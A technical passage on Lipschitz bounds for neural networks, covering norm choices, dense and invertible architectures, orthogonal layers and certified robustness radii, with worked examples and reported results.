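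*Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving partial differential equations with neural networks, uses this freedom to measure inputs in the 2-norm and hidden features in the ∞-norm. The resulting scalar networks are 1-Lipschitz with respect to the 2-norm. For a vector output, the paper runs $d_1$ scalar networks in parallel. If each has Lipschitz constant $K$, the concatenation bound gives a constant of at most $\sqrt{d_1}\,K$ for the joined output in the 2-norm.

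Not every combination is practical because some mixed operator norms are hard to compute, but two families are easy. The operator norm from the 1-norm to the $r$-norm is the largest $r$-norm of any column. The operator norm from the $s$-norm to the ∞-norm is the largest norm of any row, measured with the conjugate exponent of $s$. The operator norm from the 2-norm to the ∞-norm, as in the networks just described, can therefore be computed in one pass through the matrix.

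The opposite direction is hard. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if $p \neq 1,2,\infty$* (2009) explains that, for inputs in the ∞-norm, the largest stretch always occurs at a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1, and there are $2^n$ such vectors. More generally, the survey of earlier results in *Approximating $q \rightarrow p$ Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) says that exact computation is NP-hard whenever the input exponent is larger than the output exponent. Matrices without negative entries are easier, as that paper's title indicates. For a general matrix with inputs measured in the ∞-norm and outputs in the 2-norm, $\sqrt{n}\,\|W\|_2$ is an upper bound, though it may be loose.

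### A weighted maximum over the groups

Hidden norms need not be $p$-norms. For example, one can use the 2-norm within each group of features and take the maximum over the groups. Neither concatenation nor a rotation then adds a factor to the bound, so the dense layer $[x; Wx]$ above has constant 1. The next matrix can still contribute a factor of up to 2.

Weights on the groups reduce that cost. Suppose a dense block has produced groups $x_0, \dots, x_m$, and let $c_0, \dots, c_m$ be their constants according to the path-sum bound. (If a $c_j$ is zero, that group never changes and can be left out.) Measure a change $a = [a_0; \dots; a_m]$ of the joined vector by

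$$\|a\|_c = \max_j \frac{\|a_j\|_p}{c_j}.$$

Since group $j$ changes by at most $c_j$ times the change in the input, the function from the block's input to the joined vector has constant at most 1 in this norm. If the next layer applies $W = [W_0, \dots, W_m]$, then

$$\Big\|\sum_j W_j a_j\Big\|_p \le \sum_j \|W_j\|_p\, \|a_j\|_p \le \Big(\sum_j \|W_j\|_p\, c_j\Big) \|a\|_c.$$

The bracket equals the path-sum bound for the new group. Using it as the new group's weight keeps the constant of the longer joined vector at 1, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The path-sum bound is therefore an ordinary product of layer constants, in norms chosen for the block.

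In the earlier example with $W = [I, I]/\sqrt{2}$ and groups with constants 1 and 0.1, an unweighted maximum gives $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the weighted one gives 0.78.

The groups can be as small as a single entry. The constant of entry $i$ in the next layer is then $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, c_j$. For inputs in the ∞-norm, this amounts to replacing all weights by their absolute values, dropping the biases and activations, and feeding in a vector of ones. The largest output is a Lipschitz bound in the ∞-norm. Pintore and Després prove this bound for a plain chain of layers in the form

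$$\big\|\, |W_\ell| \cdots |W_1|\, |W_0| \,\big\|_\infty,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with absolute values in place of its entries, and show that it never exceeds the product of the layers' norms. For two layers that double one coordinate and halve the other, each in the opposite order, it gives 1 instead of 4. In a dense block, one simply copies the existing entries along with the new ones.

The bound also holds with the 1-norm, but taking absolute values can loosen an estimate in the 2-norm. Pintore and Després give the example of the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, whose spectral norm rises from $\sqrt{2}$ to 2 when its entries are replaced by their absolute values. They also give a sharper bound for $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, which averages over all ways of multiplying neighbouring matrices before taking absolute values, but the number of terms doubles with every layer.

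### Converting a guarantee from one norm to another

Suppose a classifier's decision provably cannot change for perturbations of size below $R$ in one norm. What does this guarantee in another norm? For a vector with $d$ entries,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \|x\|_1, \qquad \|x\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_2, \qquad \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty.$$

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$, which gives the following radii:

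| Guaranteed radius | In the 1-norm | In the 2-norm | In the ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ in the 1-norm | $R$ | $R/55.4$ | $R/3{,}072$ |
| $R$ in the 2-norm | $R$ | $R$ | $R/55.4$ |
| $R$ in the ∞-norm | $R$ | $R$ | $R$ |

These are the best conversions possible without knowing more about the classifier. An ∞-norm guarantee of radius $R$ is also a 2-norm guarantee of radius $R$, because a cube of half-width $R$ contains the ball of radius $R$. But in practice people ask for much larger radii in the 2-norm than in the ∞-norm, so neither kind of guarantee replaces the other.

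CIFAR-10 results in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) show how much a guarantee can weaken when converted from the 2-norm to the ∞-norm. The paper's network BRONet-L, built for the 2-norm, classifies 42.5% of test images correctly with a guaranteed radius of 108/255. Dividing by 55.4 gives an ∞-norm radius of about 1.95/255. At 2/255, the converted guarantee therefore covers at most 42.5% of the images, while STAPS, a method designed for ∞-norm perturbations, certifies 62.7%. However, BRONet-L classified 68.8% of the images correctly under an ∞-norm attack of size 2/255, so the converted guarantee probably understates its robustness.

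### Computing the operator norms

For $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, the column and row sums give the exact norm. For $p = 2$, the power method approaches it from below and Gram iteration from above. The earlier matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(-4, 5)$, whose spectral norm is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7082$, shows how quickly. Starting the power method from the vector $(1, 0)$, and Gram iteration from the Frobenius norm, gives:

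| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.071 |
| 1 | 6.672 | 6.729 |
| 2 | 6.7078 | 6.7083 |

Both are accurate after two steps. Gram iteration also has the advantage of needing no random starting vector. Its drawback, as Delattre and colleagues note, is that it needs the matrix itself, whereas the power method only needs a way to multiply vectors by that matrix.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that Gram iteration converges to the spectral norm if one computes the final value with any matrix norm, not just the Frobenius norm. The values are upper bounds at every step if the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, as is true of the row-sum norm. In the example, both absolute row sums of $W^\top W$ are 45, so this norm gives exactly $\sqrt{45}$ after one step.

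Convolutions also have bounds that do not depend on image size. One earlier method rearranges the filter coefficients into a matrix in four ways and multiplies the smallest of the four spectral norms by $\sqrt{hw}$, where $h$ and $w$ are the filter's height and width. This factor is 3 for a 3×3 filter. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) replaces the four matrix norms with the norm of the coefficient tensor. This norm is never larger than any of the four, so the bound is tighter.

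Other values of $p$ are rare in practice, and a 2009 hardness result gives a good reason. For any rational $p \ge 1$ other than 1 and 2, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate $\|W\|_p$ to arbitrary precision unless P = NP, even when every entry of $W$ is −1, 0 or 1.

### What standard ∞-norm networks cannot represent

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that standard networks that are 1-Lipschitz in the ∞-norm throughout cannot represent some very simple functions, whatever their size. These networks keep every absolute row sum of their weight matrices at 1 or below and use 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each entry separately. This is the simplest way to get a 1-Lipschitz bound in the ∞-norm, which seems the natural norm to use when perturbations are limited per pixel.

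The examples use inputs made of $d$ zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are at ∞-distance 1, so a 1-Lipschitz function can classify all of them with a guaranteed radius of 1/2. But for AND, OR, majority and every other non-constant function that ignores the order of the zeros and ones, there is a dataset on which no standard network achieves a radius above $1/(2d)$.

For OR, a short argument shows why. Let $e_i$ be the input with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. OR is 0 at the zero vector and 1 at every $e_i$. For any unit $u$ in the network, add up how much it changes between the zero vector and each of these inputs:

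$$T(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |u(e_i) - u(0)|.$$

Each input coordinate has $T = 1$, because only one $e_i$ changes it. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot have a larger $T$ than the largest among the units it combines. An activation cannot increase any of the terms in $T$. So $T \le 1$ for every unit at every depth, including the two class scores.

Hence, for some $e_i$, the two scores together move by at most $2/d$. The zero vector and this $e_i$ belong to different classes, so the winning leads at the two inputs add up to at most $2/d$, and one of them is at most $1/d$. Since a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can move each score by $\varepsilon$, the radius at that input is half the lead, or at most $1/(2d)$. For $d = 3{,}072$, that is about 0.00016, or 4% of a single brightness step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

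The same totals rule out approximating the maximum of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The network's output changes by at most $1/d$ between the zero vector and some $e_i$, while the maximum changes by 1. At one of these two inputs the error must therefore be at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2d}.$$

A constant output of 1/2 already has an error of at most 1/2, so a standard network can hardly improve on it when $d$ is large. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for the second-largest number, the third-largest, and so on.

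Earlier work had traced such failures to the activation function. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved that a network with spectral norms of at most 1 and increasing activations such as the ReLU is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Such a network therefore cannot represent even the absolute value of a single number. A different activation solves that problem in one dimension. However, the argument with $T(u)$ holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on single entries, even for $d = 2$. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the failure in the ∞-norm to the restricted weighted sums.

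### Sorting instead of adding

In the ∞-norm, one possible remedy is to take the maximum of $k$ entries instead of their sum (see the table at the start of this section). The sum has constant $k$, so a network must divide it by $k$ to remain 1-Lipschitz, while the maximum has constant 1 and needs no division.

Anil and colleagues had already proposed GroupSort, an activation that computes maxima by dividing the features into groups and sorting each group. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so it preserves the gradient's $p$-norm for every $p$. With suitable weight constraints, GroupSort networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function, although *Active Learning for Regression based on Wasserstein distance and GroupSort Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the networks may need to grow in depth and size as the approximation becomes more accurate.

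Depth matters in practice because people usually choose groups of two (MaxMin), so each layer can compare only pairs. Zhang and colleagues show that when a MaxMin network with at most $\log_2 d$ layers approximates the maximum, its error is at least 1/4 on some input. For an image with 3,072 entries, 11 layers are therefore too few, and earlier experiments had used no more than four. Some functions of zeros and ones require a depth proportional to $d$.

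The ∞-distance network, another remedy, replaces the weighted sum in each unit by a distance:

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

The unit $\|x - w\|_\infty + b$ is 1-Lipschitz in the ∞-norm for any $w$ and $b$. If every entry of $w$ is $-c$ for a large enough number $c$, and $b = -c$, the unit returns the largest entry of $x$. Two layers of these units can represent any Boolean function.

Zhang and colleagues combined both ideas in SortNet, whose units compute

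$$u(x) = w^\top \mathrm{sort}(\sigma(x + b)), \qquad \|w\|_1 \le 1,$$

with a separate vector $b$ for each unit. Sorting thousands of entries for every unit would be slow, so they let the weights decrease geometrically, $w_i = (1 - \rho)\rho^{i-1}$. For non-negative entries, the weighted sum then equals the average maximum that remains after one deletes each entry at random with probability $\rho$. During training, a single random deletion followed by a maximum replaces the sort.

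On CIFAR-10, SortNet classified 56.94% of test images correctly with a guaranteed ∞-norm radius of 2/255, and 40.39% with a radius of 8/255. On MNIST, it reached 93.40% at a radius of 0.3, while a GroupSort network's result was trivial. This fits the theory, since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and the GroupSort network was shallow.

Later work still uses these designs. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) builds on ∞-distance units, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses SortNet because its Lipschitz constant is known exactly. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the 2026 paper's detector rejected every adversarial example in the test and wrongly rejected 10.5% of clean images, compared with 22.0% for a detector based on SortNet's own certified radii.

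*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded set. Brau and colleagues point out that the corresponding theorem for GroupSort was proved in the ∞-norm and does not immediately transfer to the 2-norm. As far as they know, the question remains open for functions with several outputs. If each of $m$ outputs is approximated separately and the results are joined, the concatenation bound guarantees only a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{m}$ in the 2-norm, even if the target function has constant 1.

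## Scaling a dense block to a fixed Lipschitz constant

One can choose a dense block's Lipschitz bound before training and build every layer to satisfy it, rather than computing the bound afterward. The usual choice is 1, because a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. For $p = 2$, limiting the new-feature function $f$ is not enough, because the copy of $x$ in $[x; f(x)]$ already has Lipschitz constant 1, and any non-constant $f$ raises the total above 1. The copy of $x$ must therefore be scaled down too.

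### Dividing by the concatenation bound

The simplest method has two steps. First constrain $f$ to be 1-Lipschitz, for instance by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix to 1 and using 1-Lipschitz activations. Then divide the joined vector by the concatenation bound for two parts with constant 1:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,[x;\, f(x)].$$

For $N$ such parts the divisor is $\sqrt{N}$, the scaling that Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use in a network that assigns a class to every pixel. In a general $p$-norm the divisor is $N^{1/p}$, so for $p = \infty$ no division is necessary. (Rescaling alone does not make a classifier more robust, because it shrinks the differences between the class scores by the same factor.)

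In a dense block, however, each layer also divides the features that earlier layers have already divided. After three layers the joined vector is

$$\left[\frac{x_0}{\sqrt{8}};\; \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{8}};\; \frac{x_2}{2};\; \frac{x_3}{\sqrt{2}}\right],$$

where $x_0$ is the block's input and $x_i$ is what the $i$-th function computed. After $n$ layers, the input has the weight $2^{-n/2}$. For $n = 24$, the size of the third block of DenseNet-121, this is 1/4096.

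The next layer must be 1-Lipschitz, so it cannot amplify the scaled-down copy of the input, whereas a layer in an ordinary DenseNet could compensate by learning weights 4,096 times larger. Information about the input may still reach the end of the block through the newer features, which have larger weights, but the direct connection that distinguishes a DenseNet is almost lost.

### Equal weights for all groups

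A layer can shrink the old and new features by different factors. If it multiplies the old features by $a$ and the new ones by $b$, the concatenation bound is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, so any pair with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ gives a 1-Lipschitz layer.

One can use this freedom to give all groups the same weight. Layer $i$ receives $i$ groups, $x_0$ to $x_{i-1}$, and passes on $i + 1$. If the squared weights are to add up to 1, each group should have weight $1/\sqrt{i}$ before the layer and $1/\sqrt{i+1}$ after it. So the layer has to compute

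$$h_i(x) = \left[\sqrt{\frac{i}{i+1}}\; x;\;\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{i+1}}\; f_i(x)\right].$$

The squares of the two factors add up to 1, as required. The weight of the original input after $n$ layers is the product of the first factors, in which neighbouring terms cancel:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdots \frac{n}{n+1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

For 24 layers the input keeps a weight of 0.2, about 800 times as much as with division by $\sqrt{2}$.

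| Dense layers | Input weight, dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ | Input weight, equal scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.378 |
| 12 | 0.0156 | 0.277 |
| 24 | 0.00024 | 0.2 |

The drawback is that the newest features also have a weight of 0.2 at the end of a 24-layer block, compared with 0.71 under the first method.

The final weights $w_0, \dots, w_n$ can also be any other positive numbers whose squares add up to 1. With $S_i = w_0^2 + \dots + w_i^2$, layer $i$ multiplies the old features by $\sqrt{S_{i-1}/S_i}$ and the new ones by $w_i/\sqrt{S_i}$. In a 24-layer block, for example, the input can have half of the total squared weight, which gives it a weight of 0.71 and each new group a weight of 0.14.

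### Learning the weights

Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues let the network choose. Each dense layer has two learnable positive numbers, $\eta_1$ for the old features and $\eta_2$ for the new ones, and computes

$$h(x) = \big[\hat\eta_1 x;\; \hat\eta_2 f(x)\big], \qquad \hat\eta_j = \frac{\eta_j}{\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}}.$$

The pair $(\hat\eta_1, \hat\eta_2)$ always lies on the unit circle, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz whatever values training produces. Both $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ start at 1, which is equivalent to dividing by $\sqrt{2}$. The equal scheme corresponds to $\eta_1/\eta_2 = \sqrt{i}$ in layer $i$, so training could also start there.

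### Invertible dense networks

Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues developed these layers for their invertible dense network, or i-DenseNet. This generative model is a flow: an invertible function $F$ that turns images into vectors with a simple known distribution, such as a Gaussian. Running $F$ backwards on random vectors produces new images. Running it forwards gives the probability density of an existing image,

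$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_Z(F(x)) + \ln \left|\det J_F(x)\right|,$$

where $p_Z$ is the simple density and $J_F$ is the Jacobian of $F$. The determinant accounts for how much $F$ expands or compresses volume near $x$.

Each block of the model computes $F(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ is a dense block followed by a 1×1 convolution that reduces the joined features to the size of $x$. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $K < 1$, two different inputs cannot have the same output, because $x + g(x) = y + g(y)$ would imply

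$$\|x - y\| = \|g(y) - g(x)\| \le K\|x - y\|,$$

which is possible only for $x = y$. To recover $x$ from an output $y$, one repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow y - g(x).$$

As Kim and colleagues explain, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the iteration $x_{n+1} = y - g(x_n)$ converges to the unique solution of $x + g(x) = y$ from any starting point when $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $K < 1$, since each step multiplies the error by at most $K$. With $g(x) = x/2$ and $y = 3$, starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. A constant of exactly 1 would not be enough, because with $g(x) = -x$, $x + g(x)$ is 0 for every input, so the input can't be recovered.

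The condition also makes the determinant affordable. The Jacobian of $F$ is $I + J_g$, and its log-determinant has the series

$$\ln \det(I + J_g) = \mathrm{tr}\left(J_g - \frac{J_g^2}{2} + \frac{J_g^3}{3} - \dots\right),$$

which converges when $\|J_g\|_2 < 1$. Cutting the series off would bias the result. Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, instead stop after a random number of terms and weight the terms so that the average is correct. Their model, the Residual Flow, uses ordinary convolutional networks for $g$, and the i-DenseNet replaces them with dense blocks.

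To keep $K$ below 1, the i-DenseNet uses spectral normalisation on its weight matrices. In the version from *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018), the power method estimates the spectral norm of $W$ as $\tilde\sigma$, and if $\tilde\sigma$ exceeds a chosen $c < 1$, the network uses $cW/\tilde\sigma$ instead of $W$. Because the power method can underestimate the norm, $c$ also provides a safety margin. With $c = 0.98$, the rescaled norm stays below 1 as long as the estimate is less than 2% too low.

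Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues also applied a coefficient of 0.98 to each dense layer. With three dense layers and a final convolution of norm at most 1, the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at most $0.98^3 \approx 0.94$. In the worst case, reducing the inverse's error by a factor of 1,000 then takes 114 steps. On MNIST, where Residual Flow training was unstable, they lowered the coefficient for the weight matrices to 0.93 in all models.

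### Results on images

The measure for such models is bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value using the model's probabilities. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the i-DenseNet reached 3.25, against 3.28 for the Residual Flow. On ImageNet32, which is ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, it reached 3.98 against 4.01. The two models had almost the same number of parameters, about 25 million on CIFAR-10 and 47 million on ImageNet32. A difference of 0.03 amounts to about 92 bits per image.

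These results come from single training runs, and the two models also used different activations, LipSwish in the Residual Flow and concatenated LipSwish in the i-DenseNet. Experiments on CIFAR-10 with smaller models (8.7 million parameters) help separate the effects.

| Small model | Activation | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Residual Flow | LipSwish | 3.42 |
| i-DenseNet, dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ | LipSwish | 3.41 |
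| i-DenseNet, learned weights | LipSwish | 3.39 |
| Residual Flow | concatenated LipSwish | 3.38 |
| i-DenseNet, learned weights | concatenated LipSwish | 3.37 |

The dense blocks improved the result by only 0.01 with division by $\sqrt{2}$, and learning the weights gained another 0.02. The activation alone improved the Residual Flow by 0.04. When both models used that activation, the i-DenseNet was ahead by only 0.01. The i-DenseNet was also 145% slower to train, though 11% faster at generating images.

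Both models add uniform noise to the integer pixel values to make them continuous. Flow++, another flow, does better with noise that it learns to generate, reaching 3.08 on CIFAR-10.

Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues tried blocks of two to five dense layers, reducing the growth rate in deeper blocks to keep the number of parameters about the same. Three layers were best, with 3.37 bits per dimension, and five were worst, with 3.42. They suggest that the growth rate of 92 in the deepest blocks may have been too small, or that signals were lost as they passed through the layers. Depth and growth rate changed together, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

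They also trained the model to classify images while it learned their density. The classifier reads features from several stages of the flow, and the training objective is

$$\ln p(y \mid x) + \lambda \ln p(x),$$

with $y$ the class and $\lambda$ the importance of the density. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for three values of $\lambda$, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy, residual blocks | Accuracy, dense blocks | Bits per dimension, residual | Bits per dimension, dense |
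|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.78% | 92.40% | – | – |
| $1/D$ | 90.47% | 90.79% | 3.62 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 70.32% | 75.67% | 3.39 | 3.31 |

The dense blocks were better throughout, and by more than five percentage points for $\lambda = 1$. The models in the last row had not fully converged after 400 passes through the data, so part of that gap may reflect faster training.

In the last dense layer of most convolutional blocks, the learned weight $\hat\eta_1$ ended up close to zero and $\hat\eta_2$ close to 1. These layers discard nearly all of their input and pass on only their new features, like layers in a plain network. The earlier, smaller study of the i-DenseNet found the same pattern. A likely reason is that the block computes $x + g(x)$, so $x$ reaches the output even if $g$ does not preserve it. A classifier without this outer addition might learn different weights.

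This work was aimed at invertibility, and the paper reports no certified accuracy. The method keeps the Lipschitz constant of $g$ below 1, but $x + g(x)$ can have a constant of up to 1.94, so the whole network does not get a small one. For the 48 convolutional blocks of the CIFAR-10 model, the composition rule gives a bound of more than $10^{13}$.

### Why signals fade in 1-Lipschitz networks

A 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or shrink distances but cannot enlarge them, so later layers cannot reverse any shrinkage. The shrinkage also multiplies across layers. If each of 50 layers shrinks a change in the input by 10%, only about 0.5% of the change is left.

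A 1-Lipschitz layer can also shrink the gradient during training, and can never lengthen it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian, which has the same spectral norm as the Jacobian itself, at most 1. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) call this shrinkage gradient norm attenuation in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. The network's actual slope can end up far below the maximum its Lipschitz bound allows.

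Activation functions cause part of the loss. Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues measured it by drawing 100,000 pairs of random vectors, with each entry from a standard normal distribution, and dividing the distance after the activation by the distance before it. The averages were:

| Activation | 1 entry | 128 entries | 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| LipSwish | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
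| Concatenated LipSwish | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

LipSwish is nearly flat for most negative inputs. In the concatenated version, at least one of the two halves is steep at any input, so more of a change in the input passes through. If ten activations in a row each had the average effect, 3% of a change would remain with concatenated LipSwish and 0.1% with LipSwish. This is only a rough guide, because real features are not independent normal numbers. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of the tight constant 1.004 would lower the average fraction that remains after one concatenated activation from 0.71 to 0.50.

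Anil and colleagues saw the effect in a ReLU network and a GroupSort network that they constrained to be 10-Lipschitz and trained on MNIST. The steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to 10. A ReLU layer preserves the gradient only where its units are active, and under tighter constraints more units stayed active most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were always active and therefore acted linearly.

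Another experiment by Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues may show the same problem in an extreme form. They made the Residual Flow layers as wide and deep as those of the i-DenseNet, but used ordinary convolutions in place of concatenation. This increased the parameter count from 8.7 million to 19.1 million and worsened the CIFAR-10 result from 3.42 to 7.02 bits per dimension. They suggest attenuation was the cause, because every signal in $g$ now had to pass through all the constrained convolutions. But 7.02 is close to the 8 that a model would score by assigning equal probability to all 256 pixel values, so training may simply have failed. On two-dimensional toy data, the enlarged Residual Flow did slightly better than the original.

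### Orthogonal layers

Spectral normalisation also causes attenuation, because it controls only the largest singular value. The matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(-4, 5)$ has singular values $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt{5}$. Dividing it by its spectral norm gives singular values 1 and 1/3, so changes in one direction keep their length while those in another shrink to a third of theirs.

An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies $W^\top W = I$, has all its singular values equal to 1 and preserves every length. Anil and colleagues proved that if a network's weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

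To make a matrix orthogonal, they use an iteration due to Björck and Bowie, which in its simplest form is

$$W \leftarrow W\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - W^\top W)\right).$$

Each step of the Björck iteration changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)/2$. A singular value of 1 stays at 1, while 1/3 becomes 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and then 0.999 over five steps. Anil and colleagues run two or three steps at a time during training and 15 or more at the end. Another approach takes an arbitrary square matrix $\theta$ and computes the matrix exponential $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which is always orthogonal. For $2 \times 2$ matrices, this gives the rotations.

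Convolutions are harder. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) notes that making the matrix of filter coefficients orthogonal is generally not enough when the patches overlap. Li and colleagues instead build orthogonal convolutions from small pieces. In one dimension, let $v_i$ be the vector of channels at position $i$, and let $P$ be an orthogonal projection, such as one that keeps the first half of the channels and sets the rest to zero. A filter of width 2 computes

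$$u_i = P v_i + (I - P)\, v_{i+1}.$$

The two terms are perpendicular, so $\|u_i\|_2^2 = \|P v_i\|_2^2 + \|(I - P) v_{i+1}\|_2^2$. If the positions wrap around at the ends, summing over all $i$ gives the squared length of the input. Larger filters can be built by chaining such filters, in both directions for images. Li and colleagues call this method BCOP. It cannot represent every orthogonal convolution in two dimensions. The wrap-around is essential because with zero padding only 1×1 convolutions can be orthogonal.

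*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) applies the exponential to convolutions instead. Brau and colleagues point out that this method evaluates the first terms of a series for every input, which slows inference. They also describe LipNeXt, a recent design that learns no filters wider than one pixel. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts features to neighbouring pixels, and multiplies by $R^\top$. The shift only rearranges entries, so the layer preserves lengths.

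Li and colleagues compared BCOP with spectral normalisation by using each to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two sets of images. This distance is the largest difference a 1-Lipschitz function can have between its average values on the two sets, so a network that can use more of its permitted slope gets closer to the true distance. With the length-preserving MaxMin activation, the estimate was 9.91 for BCOP and 7.39 for spectral normalisation. With ReLU, the estimates were 8.28 and 7.06. BCOP's orthogonal convolutions and the MaxMin activation thus both helped. In separate classification experiments, spectral normalisation pushed many singular values of a trained convolution to zero.

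Batch normalisation does not fit into such a network because it rescales the channels. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, offers a centring layer as a replacement.

### Can a dense layer preserve lengths?

Skip connections are also difficult to combine with orthogonality. Li and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz residual block can preserve gradient lengths only if it is the identity plus a constant, and they leave such blocks out. In a block $\frac{1}{2}(x + f(x))$, for instance, a small change $a$ in the input changes the output by $\frac{1}{2}(a + J_f a)$. If $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, that change has the same length as $a$ only when $J_f a = a$.

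Concatenation is less restrictive. In the dense layer $[x; f(x)]/\sqrt{2}$, the squared length of the output change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|a\|_2^2 + \|J_f a\|_2^2\right),$$

which equals $\|a\|_2^2$ whenever $J_f$ preserves the length of $a$. The function $f$ can therefore be an orthogonal matrix followed by GroupSort, which is not linear. This preserves changes on the way forward, but gradients can still shrink on the way back, because the contributions from the two halves may cancel.

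*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) proves that a matrix with $W^\top W = I$ preserves all distances, but such a matrix needs at least as many rows as columns. A dense layer using one would have to add at least as many features as it receives, so the width would at least double at every layer. The last layer of DenseNet-121's third block receives 992 channels and adds only 32, so changes in most input directions don't affect its new features. Those changes remain only in the copied input. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ shortens them by 29% in that layer, while the equal scheme, whose factor here is $\sqrt{24/25}$, shortens them by 2%.

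Splitting the input avoids the division. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) proposes a skip connection that splits the channels into two groups, $x_1$ and $x_2$, before concatenating. The parts of a layer such as $[f(x_1); x_2]$ have separate inputs, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz if $f$ is. If $f$ preserves lengths, so does the layer. If $f$ keeps the number of channels the same, the width does not grow. However, the layer replaces $x_1$ with $f(x_1)$, whereas a DenseNet would keep both.

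## From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores that a network computes for an input $x$, and let $y$ be the class with the highest score, which is the prediction. The margin is the lead of $y$ over the runner-up:

$$M(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x).$$

If $F$ has the Lipschitz bound $L$ in the $p$-norm, no perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_p < \frac{M(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

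can change the prediction. The right-hand side is the certified radius of $x$. For a network with a known $L$, it takes one forward pass to compute, because the margin is the difference of two outputs. (Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It keeps their order, so one can leave it out and work with the scores before it.)

### Proof of the certificate

Let $v = F(x + \delta) - F(x)$ be the change in the scores. The lead of $y$ over another class $j$ changes by $v_y - v_j$, and

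$$|v_y - v_j| \le |v_y| + |v_j| \le 2^{1/q}\left(|v_y|^p + |v_j|^p\right)^{1/p} \le 2^{1/q}\,\|v\|_p \le 2^{1/q} L\, \|\delta\|_p.$$

The second step uses Hölder's inequality for two numbers, and the last uses the definition of a Lipschitz bound. (For $p = \infty$, the third expression is $2\max(|v_y|, |v_j|)$.) The lead over $j$ was at least $M(x)$ before the perturbation, so it stays positive if it changes by less than $M(x)$. This holds for every $j$, so $y$ still has the highest score.

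The factor $2^{1/q}$ is 1 for $p = 1$, $\sqrt{2}$ for $p = 2$ and 2 for $p = \infty$. In the ∞-norm, the winner's score can fall by $L\|\delta\|_\infty$ while the rival's rises by the same amount. In the 1-norm, the fall and the rise can add up to at most $L\|\delta\|_1$.

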